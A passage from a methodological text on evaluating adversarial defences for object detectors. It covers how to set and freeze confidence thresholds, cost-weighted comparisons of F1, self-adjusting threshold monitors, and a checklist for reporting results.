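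A stronger criticism of using clean F1 as the rule is that it may not reflect how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a missed object is as bad as λ false boxes, and a box has probability p of being right. Keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p, from a possible false alarm, and discarding it has an expected loss of λp, from a possible miss. Keeping it is at least as good when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), the rule that Taylor and colleagues propose for road scenes. With λ = 4, a box is worth keeping if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right.

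F1 has an implicit λ that varies with the detector's score. Extra boxes raise F1 when their precision exceeds half the current F1, so at the confidence threshold that maximises F1, finding one more object is worth 2/F1 − 1 false boxes. That is about 1.2 false boxes for a detector with an F1 of 0.9 and 4 for one with an F1 of 0.4. There is no reason to give a miss more weight when the detector is worse.

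An evaluator who knows how many false boxes are as bad as one miss can weight misses by that number, choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error total on clean images, and keep it fixed under attack. If one miss is as bad as 5 false boxes, the threshold is 0.4 for both A and B. The total under attack is then 220 for A and 184 for B, so B is better. If one miss is as bad as 10 false boxes, both thresholds are 0.2, the totals under attack are 264 for A and 320 for B, and A is better.

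### Systems that adjust their own threshold

Some systems change their threshold in use, and fixing a single threshold would misrepresent them. Becker and colleagues built a monitor that uses the detector's internal features for one image to predict how precision and recall depend on the threshold, then picks the threshold with the highest predicted F1. It needs no annotations in use. Its average F1 was 0.6604, which achieved almost all of the available improvement and equalled the result of looking up each threshold in a table by the image's known type of damage.

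The evaluator should then freeze the rule for choosing the threshold and test it as part of the defence, on both clean and attacked images. The monitor learned from annotated images with the same 17 kinds of damage as in the main test, so that result is weak evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar attack. An attacker might also find a patch that hides a person but keeps the monitor's input features looking normal, so that the threshold stays high. An adaptive attack therefore has to target the monitor as well as the detector.

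Simpler rules can fail too. Taylor and colleagues tested weather-specific thresholds. Using them requires knowing the weather, and attempts to estimate it from the camera image failed to identify fog.

### A reporting checklist

A report that compares defences should include the following:

1. How the evaluator divided the images into training, validation and test sets, with related images such as video frames kept together.
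2. The rule for setting the threshold, and the resulting threshold for each defence. If the rule is a recall level, a budget or a cost, the report should give the value and the reason for it.
3. Confirmation that no attacked images influenced the threshold. If the system adjusts its threshold in use, the report should describe the rule and the data used to build it.
4. The attacks, what the attacker knows about the defence and its threshold, and the number of attempts.
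5. True positives, false positives, misses, precision, recall and F1 at the frozen threshold, on clean and attacked images, along with the number of images and objects. False alerts on clean images belong here too.
6. AP on clean and attacked images from one evaluation program for all the defences, and the best F1 under attack, labelled as a maximum.
7. A curve of attacked recall against false boxes per clean image.
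8. A paired interval for each difference between defences, and the results of at least three training runs for any defence that involves training.
9. The stored boxes and scores, so that readers can apply a different threshold. For attacks adapted to the original threshold, they would need to run the attack again.
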